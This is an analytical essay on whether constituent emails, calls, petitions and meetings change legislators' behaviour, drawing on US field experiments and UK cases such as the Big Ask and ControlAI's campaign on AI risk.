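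Noticing is the hardest to study because it leaves no public record. The other three leave dated records, so a campaign can at least check whether they happened. Changing one MP's vote rarely changes the result, but a minister has to answer a written question even if few MPs care about the subject.

### The trouble with before-and-after stories

Suppose a campaign gets constituents to write to 40 MPs about an EDM, and 12 of the MPs sign it within a month. Some of them might have signed anyway, because the campaign probably chose MPs who seemed sympathetic and a month when the subject was in the news. If nine out of 40 equally sympathetic MPs signed in the same month without receiving any letters, the campaign's letters produced about three signatures. Campaigns seldom know how many similar MPs signed without receiving letters.

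MPs' own accounts don't settle whether contact from constituents changed what they did. An MP who had already decided to sign loses nothing by telling constituents that their letters were persuasive. Campaign groups also tend to publicise the MPs they won over and say less about those who ignored them.

Larger studies can have the same weakness. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, Smith (2015), a former Missouri state senator, analysed how campaign donations, lobbying and constituents' activism affect whether bills pass. He found that donations had no statistically significant effect, and concluded that pressure from constituents may matter more. But a popular bill will attract more messages and more votes, even if no legislator reads the messages.

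An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which politicians hear from constituents. Those who are contacted and those who aren't should then be equally sympathetic on average, and the same news reaches both groups. The audit studies of MPs' replies also used random assignment, but to learn about influence, researchers have to record what politicians do after they are contacted.

### Emails to legislators in New Hampshire

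The first such experiment on email was Bergan (2009), in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* Daniel Bergan, a researcher at Michigan State University, worked with a coalition that wanted New Hampshire to make workplaces smoke-free. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review for campaigners, describes the design. Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails only to legislators in one of them. Bergan then compared how the groups voted on two important votes. (Magee treats the 120 as the whole legislature, but New Hampshire has more than 400 legislators.)

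The emails raised support by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to MSUToday, the university's news site. *Writing Your Representatives*, an effective altruism forum post reviewing this research, points out that each legislator who was sent emails received only about three on average. The reviewer was shocked that so few emails could have such an effect, but found it easier to believe after working out that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

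The true effect could easily be much smaller. If half of the 120 legislators were in each group, a simple comparison of the groups has a margin of error of up to about 18 points either way. A study of that size will usually miss a 5-point effect, and will find it statistically significant only if chance makes it look several times larger. So the result is better evidence that emails had some effect than that the effect was as large as 20 points.

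*Writing Your Representatives* says the emails were probably mostly form letters, though Bergan's article doesn't specify. If so, this is rare evidence that template emails can change votes, at least where legislators receive few of them.

### Phone calls to legislators in Michigan

Bergan suggested that phone calls and visits might work better than emails. In 2011, Bergan and a colleague, Richard Cole, tested calls in Michigan, where the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan and its partners were campaigning for a law requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. The researchers randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm rang people in the chosen districts, read them a short description of the bill, asked if they would tell their legislator to support it, and immediately connected those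 who agreed.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. This estimate must also be imprecise. If the four groups were the same size, only 37 legislators received no calls, and a few of them voting differently would have changed the result noticeably.

Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those assigned 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so a few calls may be enough. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from more calls, but it gives organisers a reason to spread calls across many legislators before making more to any one of them.

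The effect also did not appear to depend on the legislator's party or gender or on how competitive the district was. But the study included so few legislators that it could have detected only large differences, so calls may still work better on some legislators than on others. Bergan said in MSUToday that other research suggests policymakers dismiss messages from constituents who disagree with them. MPs could do the same, even though they reply to those constituents about as often as to those who agree with them.

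Bergan warns that the effects would presumably be smaller for more publicised and polarising issues. Bullying got little media coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on the bill. A narrow proposal on AI, such as a duty to report serious incidents, might be similar. A proposal to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that would exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would probably attract far more attention and organised opposition.

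### Why might a few messages work?

One explanation is that legislators don't know what their constituents think, and change their behaviour when they find out. In an experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, legislators in New Mexico changed their votes after receiving reports of their constituents' opinions. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2015) re-examined that experiment. In all of these studies, information can spill over between groups because legislators talk to each other. If a legislator who receives a report or a call tells a colleague in the control group, the two groups become more alike and a simple comparison may understate the effect.

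This explanation fits AI risk fairly well, since an MP may have no idea whether anyone in the constituency worries about it. It would also explain why the first few messages matter most, because the MP learns much less from a second dozen than from the first. But politicians aren't always interested in this information, as the American legislators who ignored free polling data showed.

In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) argue that local action on climate change faces three obstacles: politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters, the wait before politicians can claim credit, and distrust of a proposal's source. If they are right, constituents can help correct the mistaken beliefs, but they may need an expert's help to overcome the distrust. The researchers tested their argument in a field experiment with local officials in six countries.

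### Experiments in which advocates had little effect

Not every kind of contact works, even in American state legislatures. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about bills or budget items. In all four, the lobbying failed to increase legislators' public support for those bills or items.

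In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in a southern state on bills in one-on-one meetings, reaching 22 of the 24 assigned. These legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they heard about, compared with 16.3% in the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When a member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings, legislators co-sponsored 26.7%. Much of that gain came from the staff member happening to be assigned more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated gain to about 4 percentage points.

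The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where representatives of colleges asked roughly 200 legislators to tweet their support for education funding. No more than 3.4% of legislators in any group did so, whether or not they had received a research report. These experiments could have detected an effect of around 12 percentage points, which another study had found, but not one of 1 or 2.

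The results may differ because the advocates in these experiments offered facts about policy, whereas the callers in Michigan mainly showed that voters cared. Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan, which found some evidence that calls from constituents affected state legislators but no effect from calls by an interest group's staff. Being a constituent may therefore give a volunteer more influence over an MP than knowing a lot about AI.

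Constituents' messages can't influence legislators who don't read them. New Hampshire lets residents register opinions on bills online before a public hearing. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* analyses votes and concludes that this testimony may not have much impact. The organisation's staff have heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard it. One representative proposed a bill to make committees report how public comments had influenced their recommendations, but the House rejected it, partly because members feared it would be burdensome. The analysis was not an experiment, but it concerns the same legislature in which three emails apparently changed votes. Legislators may pay more attention to an email sent directly to them than to an entry in a long online list.

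*Policy Influence*, a study of how US government agencies make rules, finds little evidence that public pressure campaigns aimed at officials make lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they recruited more members of Congress, but those members sided more often with business-led coalitions than with the public interest groups that run most of the campaigns.

### Letters to English councillors

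The closest British experiment involved local councillors. For *Who Listens to the Grass Roots?*, Richardson and John (2012) recruited citizens' groups in eight local authority areas that were campaigning on issues that mattered to them. The groups wrote to 248 randomly selected councillors, giving some a lot of information and others little, and the researchers monitored the responses.

The extra information made no difference to the response overall, but it made councillors more likely to pass the letter to another expert or professional. Richardson and John conclude that councillors treated a well-informed letter as a cue to defer to professionals rather than deal with the request themselves.

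Every councillor in the study received a letter, so the study can't show whether writing is better than not writing. It tests only whether including research makes a difference, and research seems to change who handles a letter to a councillor. An MP might similarly forward a technical letter about AI to a minister. A constituent who wants the MP's own opinion or a specific action would do better to ask for that plainly and keep the technical material short.

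The main experiments compare as follows.

| Who received the contact | What they received | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 New Hampshire legislators | About three emails each, or none | Two votes | About 20 points more support |
| 148 Michigan legislators | A target of 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none | Final vote on a bill | 11–12 points more support |
| 81 legislators in a southern US state | Briefings from an advocate or a staff member, or none | Co-sponsorship of bills | No clear effect from the advocate, some from the staff member |
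| About 200 legislators in a northern US state, in three experiments | Information from college lobbyists, or none | Supportive tweets | No clear effect |
| 248 English councillors | A letter with much or little information | Response to the letter | No overall difference, but more letters passed to experts |

### What carries over to MPs?

An MP represents far more people than a New Hampshire legislator, and receives far more email. Three emails to a legislator who represents 3,000 people is one for every thousand. The equivalent for an MP, who represents about 105,000 people (the usual figure of 73,000 counts only registered voters), is about 105 emails. That is some 40 times what a campaign with 50,000 supporters would produce per MP at the rate in the People's Vote experiment. New Hampshire also pays its legislators only $100 a year and gives most of them no personal staff, so they are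 more likely to read their own email.

Michigan is a better comparison for size. Its lower house has 110 members for about 10 million people, so each represents around 90,000, slightly fewer than an MP does. If 22 calls can influence a legislator with that many constituents, the size of a British constituency alone is no reason to think contact is useless.

Party discipline is the bigger obstacle. On most important votes, the whips tell MPs how to vote, and MPs nearly always comply. Those who don't may lose the chance of promotion or be suspended from the parliamentary party. In July 2024, the Labour leadership suspended seven MPs for voting against the government over the two-child limit on benefits. An MP who has been told how to vote needs a much stronger reason to change that vote than a Michigan legislator whose party had no clear position on bullying.

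The review *Writing Your Representatives* guesses that messaging campaigns should work roughly as well in any representative democracy as in America. This seems too optimistic for votes in the Commons. The review estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in the US Congress. To get these figures, it reduces the experiments' effects to be cautious, then divides them by the number of messages. But the Michigan experiment found no extra effect from extra calls, so an effect per message may not mean much. The review calls the evidence weak and gives no figure for Britain.

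MPs can still influence their party collectively despite party discipline. If 100 government backbenchers privately warn the whips that constituents are angry, the government may amend its own bill, and all 100 can then vote for it. In summer 2025, more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment that would have stopped a bill to cut disability benefits, and the government dropped the most contested cuts. An experiment that counted votes would miss most of this influence, because it happens before the final vote.

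Party discipline is also weaker for the smaller steps. Whips have less reason to object when a backbencher tables a question about AI safety than when the same MP opposes a government bill. The American experiments are least informative about these steps, since the two that used constituents measured only votes.

Public anger can also change what MPs say without changing what the government does. During the row over Dominic Cummings in 2020, MPs' inboxes filled with angry personal emails, and dozens of Conservative MPs went against their leader by publicly calling for Cummings to go. They might have done so because of the newspapers or their own opinions rather than the emails. The prime minister kept Cummings until November.

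### Petition signatures and debates

The best British evidence that MPs respond to local opinion comes from petitions on Parliament's website. The site publishes how many people in each constituency have signed, and Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures. In a 2021 article in *Legislative Studies Quarterly*, Jack Blumenau used these figures to study which MPs took part in the debates. He found that MPs put more effort into supporting petitions that were more popular in their own constituencies.

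This is a correlation, so it has the same problem as the before-and-after stories. An MP for a farming area would probably speak in a debate on farm subsidies even if the website didn't show how many constituents had signed. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for political science textbooks, the relationship was considerably stronger in safe seats. That would be surprising if MPs took part mainly to win votes, because those in marginal seats have more to gain. It fits better with MPs speaking out of duty, or because they share their constituents' concerns.

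Matthews, in *The value of ‘between-election’ political participation*, found significant apathy towards petitions among MPs, and occasionally antipathy. Some MPs worried that petitions could undermine their relationship with constituents. Martin, in *E-petitioning Parliament*, studied animal welfare petitions through research with their creators, campaigners and the MPs who supported them. These MPs are likely to be more enthusiastic about petitions than the average MP.

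MPs who dislike petitions in general can still turn up when many of their own constituents have signed one. Petitions are also easier to count than mass emails. An MP's office may never tally its emails about AI, but anyone can look up on the petition website how many people in the constituency signed a petition about it. As with template emails, however, you can tell little from the number about how strongly people feel.

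### The Big Ask

Campaigners often cite the Big Ask as evidence that letters to MPs can produce a law. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched the campaign in 2005 to call for a law committing the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions every year. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 of the 646 MPs signed an early day motion calling for a bill. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

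Each MP received an average of about 310 letters, or two a week over the three years. That is not many by today's standards, but it is far more than most campaigns manage, and a steady stream is harder to forget than one surge. Nearly two-thirds of the Commons signed the EDM, a remarkable share given that ministers and whips don't normally sign. The timing also fits the campaign's account. The EDM lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in November 2006, and the government formally announced its bill at the start of the next one.

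Neil Carter and Mike Childs make the fullest case for the campaign in a 2018 article in *Environmental Politics*. They describe Friends of the Earth as a policy entrepreneur, meaning an organisation that promotes a ready-made solution and is prepared when politicians become willing to adopt it. This explanation is more convincing than crediting the letters alone. But Childs worked for Friends of the Earth, so the article is partly an insider's account.

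Party competition could explain much of the result. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to change the party's image. In September 2006 he joined Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate bill. The Liberal Democrats wanted one too, so the Labour government risked looking less green than both its main rivals. It announced the bill that November. Cameron might have chosen the same strategy without any letters, or the letters might have helped convince him that it would be popular.

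Friends of the Earth was also not the only group campaigning. From 2005 the Stop Climate Chaos coalition brought together environmental groups, development charities and others. In October 2006 the government published the Stern Review, which argued that ignoring climate change would cost far more than acting on it. Ministers who acted after that had an economic argument for doing so, as well as many letters from the public.

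The letters probably deserve most credit for the EDM, which was easy for MPs to sign and which constituents could ask for by name. They deserve less for the final votes, because only a handful of MPs opposed the bill and by then the government supported it, so the whips were on the campaign's side. The letters may have mattered most in between, by helping to persuade the government that a bill was worth parliamentary time, but nobody can now measure that. Friends of the Earth could have learned more by starting its letter-writing in randomly chosen constituencies and checking whether those MPs signed sooner, though few campaigns would be willing to delay their work in half the country.

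The Act also set limits on emissions over five-year periods instead of the legally binding yearly cut originally requested. A campaign that gets a law may still have to compromise on what is in it.

### When heavy correspondence fails

The bill to allow same-sex marriage in England and Wales is a counterexample. Many MPs said the letters they received were heavily against it, and more than half a million people signed a petition organised by its main opponents. But in February 2013 the Commons approved the bill in principle by 400 votes to 175.

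MPs had a free vote, meaning their parties did not tell them how to vote, so party discipline can't explain why the letters failed. Some MPs probably saw the letters as the work of organised churches and campaign groups. National polls generally showed more support than opposition, which gave MPs a reason to think the letters they received were unrepresentative. Other MPs had strong convictions of their own.

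The letters may still have influenced some MPs. Slightly more Conservatives voted against the bill than for it, despite Cameron's support. Without a comparison group, it is hard to prove whether the letters affected these MPs, and it is just as hard to prove that the Big Ask's letters changed the law.

A free vote makes it easier for a constituent to influence an MP because it removes the whip's instruction. But parties usually allow free votes on matters of conscience, such as abortion and assisted dying, on which many MPs are hard to persuade. Contact would probably have most influence on a free vote about something the MP had barely considered. A private member's bill on AI could lead to such a vote, because parties often leave MPs to decide for themselves on these bills. Supporters may need 100 MPs to vote to end the debate, on a Friday when most would rather be in their constituencies.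 A constituent whose MP already agrees with the bill could therefore still help by asking them to be there.

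## What happens when a constituent raises policy face to face?

At a surgery, a constituent can expect about 15 to 20 minutes with the MP and a caseworker, and can ask for an answer on the spot. But most people who go to surgeries want help with a personal problem, and some MPs reserve their appointments for them. Research on surgeries is mostly about these visitors too. The experiments on emails and phone calls didn't test visits, and nobody appears to have measured whether a visit about policy achieves more than a letter.

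### Getting an appointment

According to Crewe, MPs hold surgeries weekly or fortnightly, mainly to discuss their more complex cases. Many also offer appointments online or by phone. The Labour MP Samantha Dixon offers these every week and sees people in person on two Saturday mornings a month (*Arrange an appointment*).

Constituents may have to wait for a surgery appointment. Kerry McCarthy's *Constituency Surgery Booking Form* adds people to a waiting list. Rebecca Smith's *Surgeries* showed both of her January 2025 sessions as fully booked while she was taking appointments for February.

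MPs disagree about whether policy is a good reason to come to a surgery. Mary Macleod, a Conservative MP until 2015, usually reserved appointments for urgent personal problems and asked people with a policy issue to write instead. The Conservative MP Aphra Brandreth invited constituents to her August 2025 surgeries to discuss "any local or national matter". UK Parliament advises people to phone the office or make a surgery appointment if they have had no reply to a letter or email after about two weeks, and does not limit this advice to casework. A constituent should therefore tell the office that the subject is policy and ask whether a surgery is the right place for it.

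Ministers may be stricter about what people can raise at a surgery. Stephen Kinnock's *Port Talbot advice surgery* lists benefits, immigration and pensions among the subjects he can help with, and he asks people who want to contact him as Secretary of State for Wales to email instead.

### In the room and afterwards

Jonathan Lord, MP for Woking until 2024, gave each constituent 20 minutes at his *Advice Surgeries*. Kinnock's surgery lasted two hours, long enough for six such appointments.

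Most MPs bring at least one member of staff to a surgery, usually a caseworker, who takes notes. w4mp's *Preparing for a Constituency Surgery* says that a local councillor usually also attends, to help people whose problem is the council's responsibility. It tells caseworkers to prepare a registration form for each visitor's concern, which can be about national policy. The caseworker also drafts most of the letters that follow, so it helps to make sure that both the MP and the caseworker have understood a policy request.

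What visitors say can reach Parliament. An MP explains in *Inside the engine room driving an MP's work* (Woking News & Mail) that caseworkers pass on what matters locally so that the MP can raise it in speeches and written questions.

Lord told people at the end of the meeting what he would do, and Macleod wrote to them afterwards to say what she had done. An MP can promise to write to a minister or table a question, but not that the minister will agree. In a 20-minute meeting, few MPs are likely to promise to vote against their party.

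### How security has changed access

In June 2016 a far-right extremist murdered Jo Cox, the Labour MP for Batley and Spen, outside the library where she was about to hold a surgery. In October 2021 an Islamist terrorist stabbed the Conservative MP David Amess to death during a surgery in Leigh-on-Sea (Politics.co.uk, *Conservative MP Sir David Amess murdered at constituency surgery*). Amess's killer had booked an appointment by pretending he was about to move to the area.

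The House of Commons issued new advice to MPs the same month. *Running a Safe Surgery* (2021) recommends appointments because they give staff time to check who a visitor is, where they live and why they want to come, and it suggests giving the exact address only to people who have booked. It advises MPs not to meet an unknown constituent alone, and to sit nearest the exit with a table between them and the visitor. Public money is available for licensed guards, who may search people on the way in. The advice also says that these checks should not stop people from seeing their MP, and that someone without photo ID can show another document, such as a letter about benefits.

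Many MPs no longer hold drop-in surgeries, according to w4mp. In *Advice Surgeries*, Dixon and the Conservative MP Caroline Nokes both give security as the reason. The change particularly affects people who want to discuss policy, because staff who ask why they are visiting can tell them to email instead. But an MP who knows the subject in advance can read about it first, which matters more for AI than for a subject the MP discusses every week.

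Access to MPs may change again following an independent review of security for people in public life. The government announced the review on 12 October 2026 after several incidents, including the murder of Ann Widdecombe, a former Conservative minister. According to the Home Office's *Root-and-branch review of security for those in public life* (2026), the new review will build on a separate review of Amess's murder, which will consider the security of MPs in their constituencies.

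### What researchers have seen at surgeries

Emily Hofstetter and Elizabeth Stokoe of Loughborough University appear to have been the first to record surgeries and study what people said. Over six months they filmed 25 meetings at one MP's office and recorded more than 50 phone calls. The meetings lasted between 4 and 24 minutes and averaged 17. The researchers used conversation analysis, which examines transcripts in fine detail, including pauses and changes of pitch.

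The MP usually began by asking "How can we help?" *Getting service at the constituency office* (Hofstetter and Stokoe, 2018) describes how first-time visitors rarely answered with a request and instead told the story of their problem, typically for ten minutes or more. The MP and caseworkers then offered to help. *Offers of assistance in politician-constituent interaction* (Hofstetter and Stokoe, 2015) reports 250 possible offers across the meetings and calls. A tentative offer ("do you want me to…") often came first, followed by a firmer one ("I will…"). The researchers think many constituents don't know what they can ask for until they hear an offer.

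This routine suits casework better than policy. A caseworker who hears that someone's benefits have stopped knows which office to ring, but a ten-minute explanation of AI risk doesn't suggest an obvious next step. It would also leave only about seven minutes of an average meeting for the MP's response and the visitor's request.

In *Making 'politics' relevant*, Hofstetter and Stokoe found political comments in 10 of the 25 meetings, but politics was not the reason for any of those visits. The MP, who belonged to a governing party, used such comments to show that the government was already on the constituent's side. When a family whose mother had suffered neglect in a care home complained about untrained staff, the MP replied that a bill on care was returning to the Commons the following week. An MP might similarly answer a constituent worried about AI by pointing to a bill that does little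 to address their concern.

Constituents were much more guarded when they criticised the government, and nobody threatened to vote for someone else. One woman laughed as she mentioned that "our pension's been moved" and didn't say who had moved it, though the MP's own party had raised the pension age. One man suggested that the immigration authorities should give people some way to contact them. The MP treated this as part of the man's personal problem and said the office would explain his situation when it called the authorities. Constituents who agreed with the MP's party were blunter, and one called its leader, David Cameron, an "absolute gem".

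Hofstetter and Stokoe conclude that people put the social demands of the conversation ahead of their political grievances. If so, a constituent may express disagreement less clearly in person than in an email, and the MP may come away thinking the two of them agree.

In the other main study, Jo Warner of the University of Kent interviewed 13 MPs about their constituency work. Warner's *Why the constituency work of MPs bears comparison with social work* (2020) reports that the MPs believed they had to empathise with constituents to represent them. One described surgeries as "like being punched…one tragic story after another". The MPs also knew they had to be seen to empathise, whatever they really felt, so a policy visitor shouldn't take a sympathetic manner as a sign of agreement.

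The MPs had mixed views of their own power. One said, "I just have headed notepaper". Others talked about "going nuclear" by naming and shaming an organisation in the Commons, but felt they had to be careful not to overuse it.

Both studies are mostly about casework. The recordings come from a single office when no election was near, and people with a strong political agenda may have refused to take part. The studies can't show how many people across the country visit their MP about policy, or how an MP responds when policy is the whole purpose of the visit. The researchers also didn't check whether the political comments they recorded affected anything the MP did later.

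### Should policy visitors use a surgery?

A visitor competes with far fewer people for the MP's attention than someone who sends an email. An MP who sees six people every fortnight has about 150 appointments a year, while an office that receives 400 to 500 emails a week gets more than 20,000 a year. Staff can answer an email with a stored reply, but at a surgery the MP has to respond in person, and the constituent can follow up if the answer is vague. The MP can also be confident that the visitor is a real person who lives in the constituency and cared enough to come.

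MPs have their own reasons to welcome meetings with constituents. The Labour MP Lizzi Collinge told Lilly that an MP is likely to get more praise for an hour in a church hall than for an hour in a select committee.

However, a constituent who books a surgery appointment to discuss policy may take the place of somebody who needs help with housing or benefits. If an MP offers about 150 appointments a year, ten campaigners who book separately would use about 7% of them. Losing an appointment matters less in an emergency, because McCarthy and Lord both tell people with urgent problems not to wait for a surgery. w4mp also says that offices treat a case the same way whether or not the constituent attends a surgery. Losing an appointment matters more for people who struggle to explain a complicated problem in writing, since they may need a meeting much more than a campaigner does.

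Policy is also part of an MP's job. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP, told Lilly that Parliament needs more MPs with the "bandwidth to think" about legislation and big policy challenges. A constituent can reasonably ask to discuss these topics, but should first ask for a meeting outside the surgery. If the office offers a surgery appointment instead, the constituent has little reason to feel guilty about accepting it.

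### Other ways to meet an MP

RSPB's *Emailing your MP* advises the bird charity's supporters to say whether they want a surgery appointment or a longer meeting, how many people will come and which issues they want to raise. Constituents who meet the MP together take up less of the MP's time than they would separately, and show that more than one person cares.

The Wildlife Trusts' *Meeting your representatives* asks supporters to encourage their MP to hold a "nature surgery", a constituency session on wildlife and climate that the charities offer to organise or host. A local group could propose a similar session on AI, which would not take appointments away from constituents who need help with problems such as housing. Some MPs also hold coffee mornings or pub evenings where constituents can raise any subject.

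Constituents can also go to Westminster, for instance to join a mass lobby, and arrange to meet their MPs there in advance. UK Parliament's *Lobbying Parliament* says they may bring literature about their subject but may have to cover clothing with political slogans. It also says they can't protest in Central Lobby, the hall where visitors wait for MPs. Supporters of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, met MPs in June 2026.

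The environmental groups in the Climate Coalition organised a much larger event in July 2025. More than 5,000 people travelled to Westminster, according to mySociety's *The Climate Coalition Mass Lobby* (2025). mySociety gave them local facts and figures, and the charity Hope for the Future advised them on how to talk to MPs. About 200 MPs held meetings, usually with five to ten constituents each. That suggests only 1,000 to 2,000 people got a proper meeting, though the number would be higher if some MPs met several groups. Important votes also called some MPs away unexpectedly.

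Even so, it is impressive that about 200 MPs, nearly a third of the Commons, met their constituents about one subject in a day. A group with a few hundred supporters would probably get more from meeting MPs in their constituencies, where travel costs less and MPs are less likely to have to leave for a vote.

A constituent can also go to Parliament without an appointment and ask for their MP by filling in a green card. According to *Political*, a guide from the protest group Extinction Rebellion, the visitor goes through security at the Cromwell Green entrance, which can take 20 minutes, then fills in the card in Central Lobby and hands it to the information desk. If the MP is unavailable, the card at least shows that the constituent came. In the 1990s, Lewis warned in *Queues for action*, an article in The Independent, that an MP who did appear might have time only for a quick chat on a bench,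 though some invited constituents to tea.

An older UK Parliament guide says constituents can come to Central Lobby to see their MP when the Commons is sitting, but recommends making an appointment. Parliament's current advice on lobbying doesn't mention green cards, so anyone planning to use one should check with Parliament first.

### Do meetings work?

MPs say they like meeting people. Kopsch reports that when nfpSynergy asked MPs about their favourite campaigning tactics, 18% named drop-ins, 14% parliamentary events, 13% direct engagement and only 9% brief emails. The drop-ins were probably events that charities hold in Parliament, not surgeries, because MPs liked being able to fit them around a busy day. None of the MPs mentioned online meetings. As with emails, the tactics MPs prefer may not be the ones that influence them.

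Hope for the Future, a charity based in Sheffield, is one of the best-known groups that help constituents talk to their MPs about climate change. Its *We exist to drive inclusive action on climate change* describes an approach that aims to build a long-term relationship with the politician. Supporters learn to communicate with empathy, find common ground and ask for effective action. The charity also organises local events, and had worked with 11 MPs on these over two years, according to SMK's *Emma Stevens, Hope for the Future*.

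The University of Sheffield's Grantham Centre, whose research students work with the charity, says that 90% of its engagements with MPs are successful, but doesn't define success. That rate would be extraordinary if the MP had to do something they would not otherwise have done, but unsurprising if they only had to agree to keep in touch. There appears to be no independent evaluation to settle this. WWF's *Join mass lobby* similarly says "We know this works" about past mass lobbies, without giving evidence.

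Campaigns' own accounts are more specific. Zero Hour, which campaigns for the Climate and Nature Bill, says that after local supporters of the bill met Lee Dillon, the Liberal Democrat MP for Newbury, he agreed to join a group of MPs working on the subject and to write to two cabinet ministers. He also invited them to present their views to a cross-party group of MPs in Parliament. In Greenpeace's *We can’t leave getting involved to someone else*, a volunteer called Alistair describes giving the Cambridge MP, Daniel Zeichner, a pamphlet of responses to a local survey. Zeichner didn't accept all the volunteers' requests but agreed to meet them again.

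These meetings led to promises that the campaigners could check, which is more than most people get from an email. But campaign groups choose which meetings to publicise, and Dillon might have agreed to the same requests by letter. In the closest experiment, a disabled veteran briefed American state legislators in person, with no clear effect on whether they co-sponsored bills. The veteran came as an advocate, so the experiment doesn't show how legislators would have responded to their own constituents.

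## What have letters, meetings and briefings achieved for UK campaigns on AI risk?

UK groups campaigning on AI risk have got well over 100 parliamentarians to sign a statement, and a few to table an amendment, introduce a bill and lead debates. None of this appears to have changed the law. Paid staff who approached politicians directly won most of the signatures. The main campaign itself estimates that 4% to 8% came from constituents' emails.

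### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent the development of superintelligence, began approaching UK parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff offer each politician a briefing on the risk of human extinction and ask them to sign a statement. They then ask those who sign to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, which recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. Both writers disclose the conflict of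 interest and invite criticism.

The signatures are easier to check than most campaign claims, because ControlAI publishes the names. In May, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed 44 MPs, about 7% of the total, and 44 members of the House of Lords. Those 88 names are slightly fewer than the 93 in the assessment.

The statement is milder than ControlAI's own aims. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence. Labour promised this regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour backbencher can sign without contradicting the party. lgonza rates the statement as a demanding request to make of a politician, but that rating seems too high.

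About 48.5% of the briefed politicians who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. This rate is high, but politicians who accept a meeting about extinction from an unfamiliar group are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI had met fewer than a tenth of the UK's roughly 1,700 parliamentarians.

Some politicians also signed without a briefing. If ControlAI had held exactly 160 meetings, each with a different uncommitted politician, a 48.5% signing rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting started. A short written request may therefore have been enough for many signatories.

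The published total has barely changed since May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported more than 125 supporters in July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gave over 125 in August. Some may no longer hold office, because 25 of the signatories sat in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which held elections two days after the May count. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* had described the group's message as spreading "faster and faster". The flat total doesn't fit well with that, although by the autumn ControlAI was asking politicians to back a ban instead.

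### Was this unusually fast?

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. But that depends on adding MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures together. The table counts only MPs, using ControlAI's public list and the assessment's figures for two of the other campaigns.

| Campaign | MPs who gave support | Period | MPs per year |
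|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 44 | 16 months | 33 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |

On this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge. Both of those campaigns had easier subjects. When the People's Pledge began, polls already showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The assessment also compared ControlAI only with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so roughly matching Zero Hour's pace is a good result for about three staff working on an unfamiliar subject.

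Half of ControlAI's Westminster support also came from peers, whom no volunteer could have approached as a constituent.

### How many emails did constituents send?

About 50,000 of the more than 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list are in the UK. They had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza credits the emails with five to ten signatures, which is about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

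If all the emails went to MPs, each MP received an average of about 15 over 16 months, or roughly one a month, which their offices would hardly notice. Most of the emails came after mid-2025, so they had less time to have an effect than the briefings did.

In ControlAI's impact report, Andrea (2026), who works for the group, gives a much larger figure of more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people in the US and UK combined between December 2024 and January 2026. That is over five messages per person, which is plausible in the US, where each constituent can write to two senators and a representative. If British supporters had sent only a little over 10,000 messages by May, they can't have sent much more than 6% of the total.

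ControlAI's *Write to your MP*, the page with its email tool, gave a UK-only count of just over 3,000 people in September 2025. The group reported briefing 279 politicians by March 2026 and more than 400 by August, but these totals include the US, Canada and Germany. In the UK, it had briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office.

The estimate of five to ten signatures is uncertain because many MPs probably received both emails and an invitation to a briefing. An MP who got 20 emails, accepted a briefing and then signed might have been persuaded by the emails, the briefing or only the two together. If all five to ten were MPs, emails would account for 11% to 23% of the 44 MPs on the list. That percentage measures what constituents achieved better than a share of all 125 signatories does, because it leaves out the peers.

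### Emails and briefings compared in hours

A rough way to compare the methods is to divide the time each took by the number of signatures it won. If each email took two minutes to send, 10,000 emails took about 330 hours. That is about 33 hours per signature if the emails won ten signatures, or 67 if they won five.

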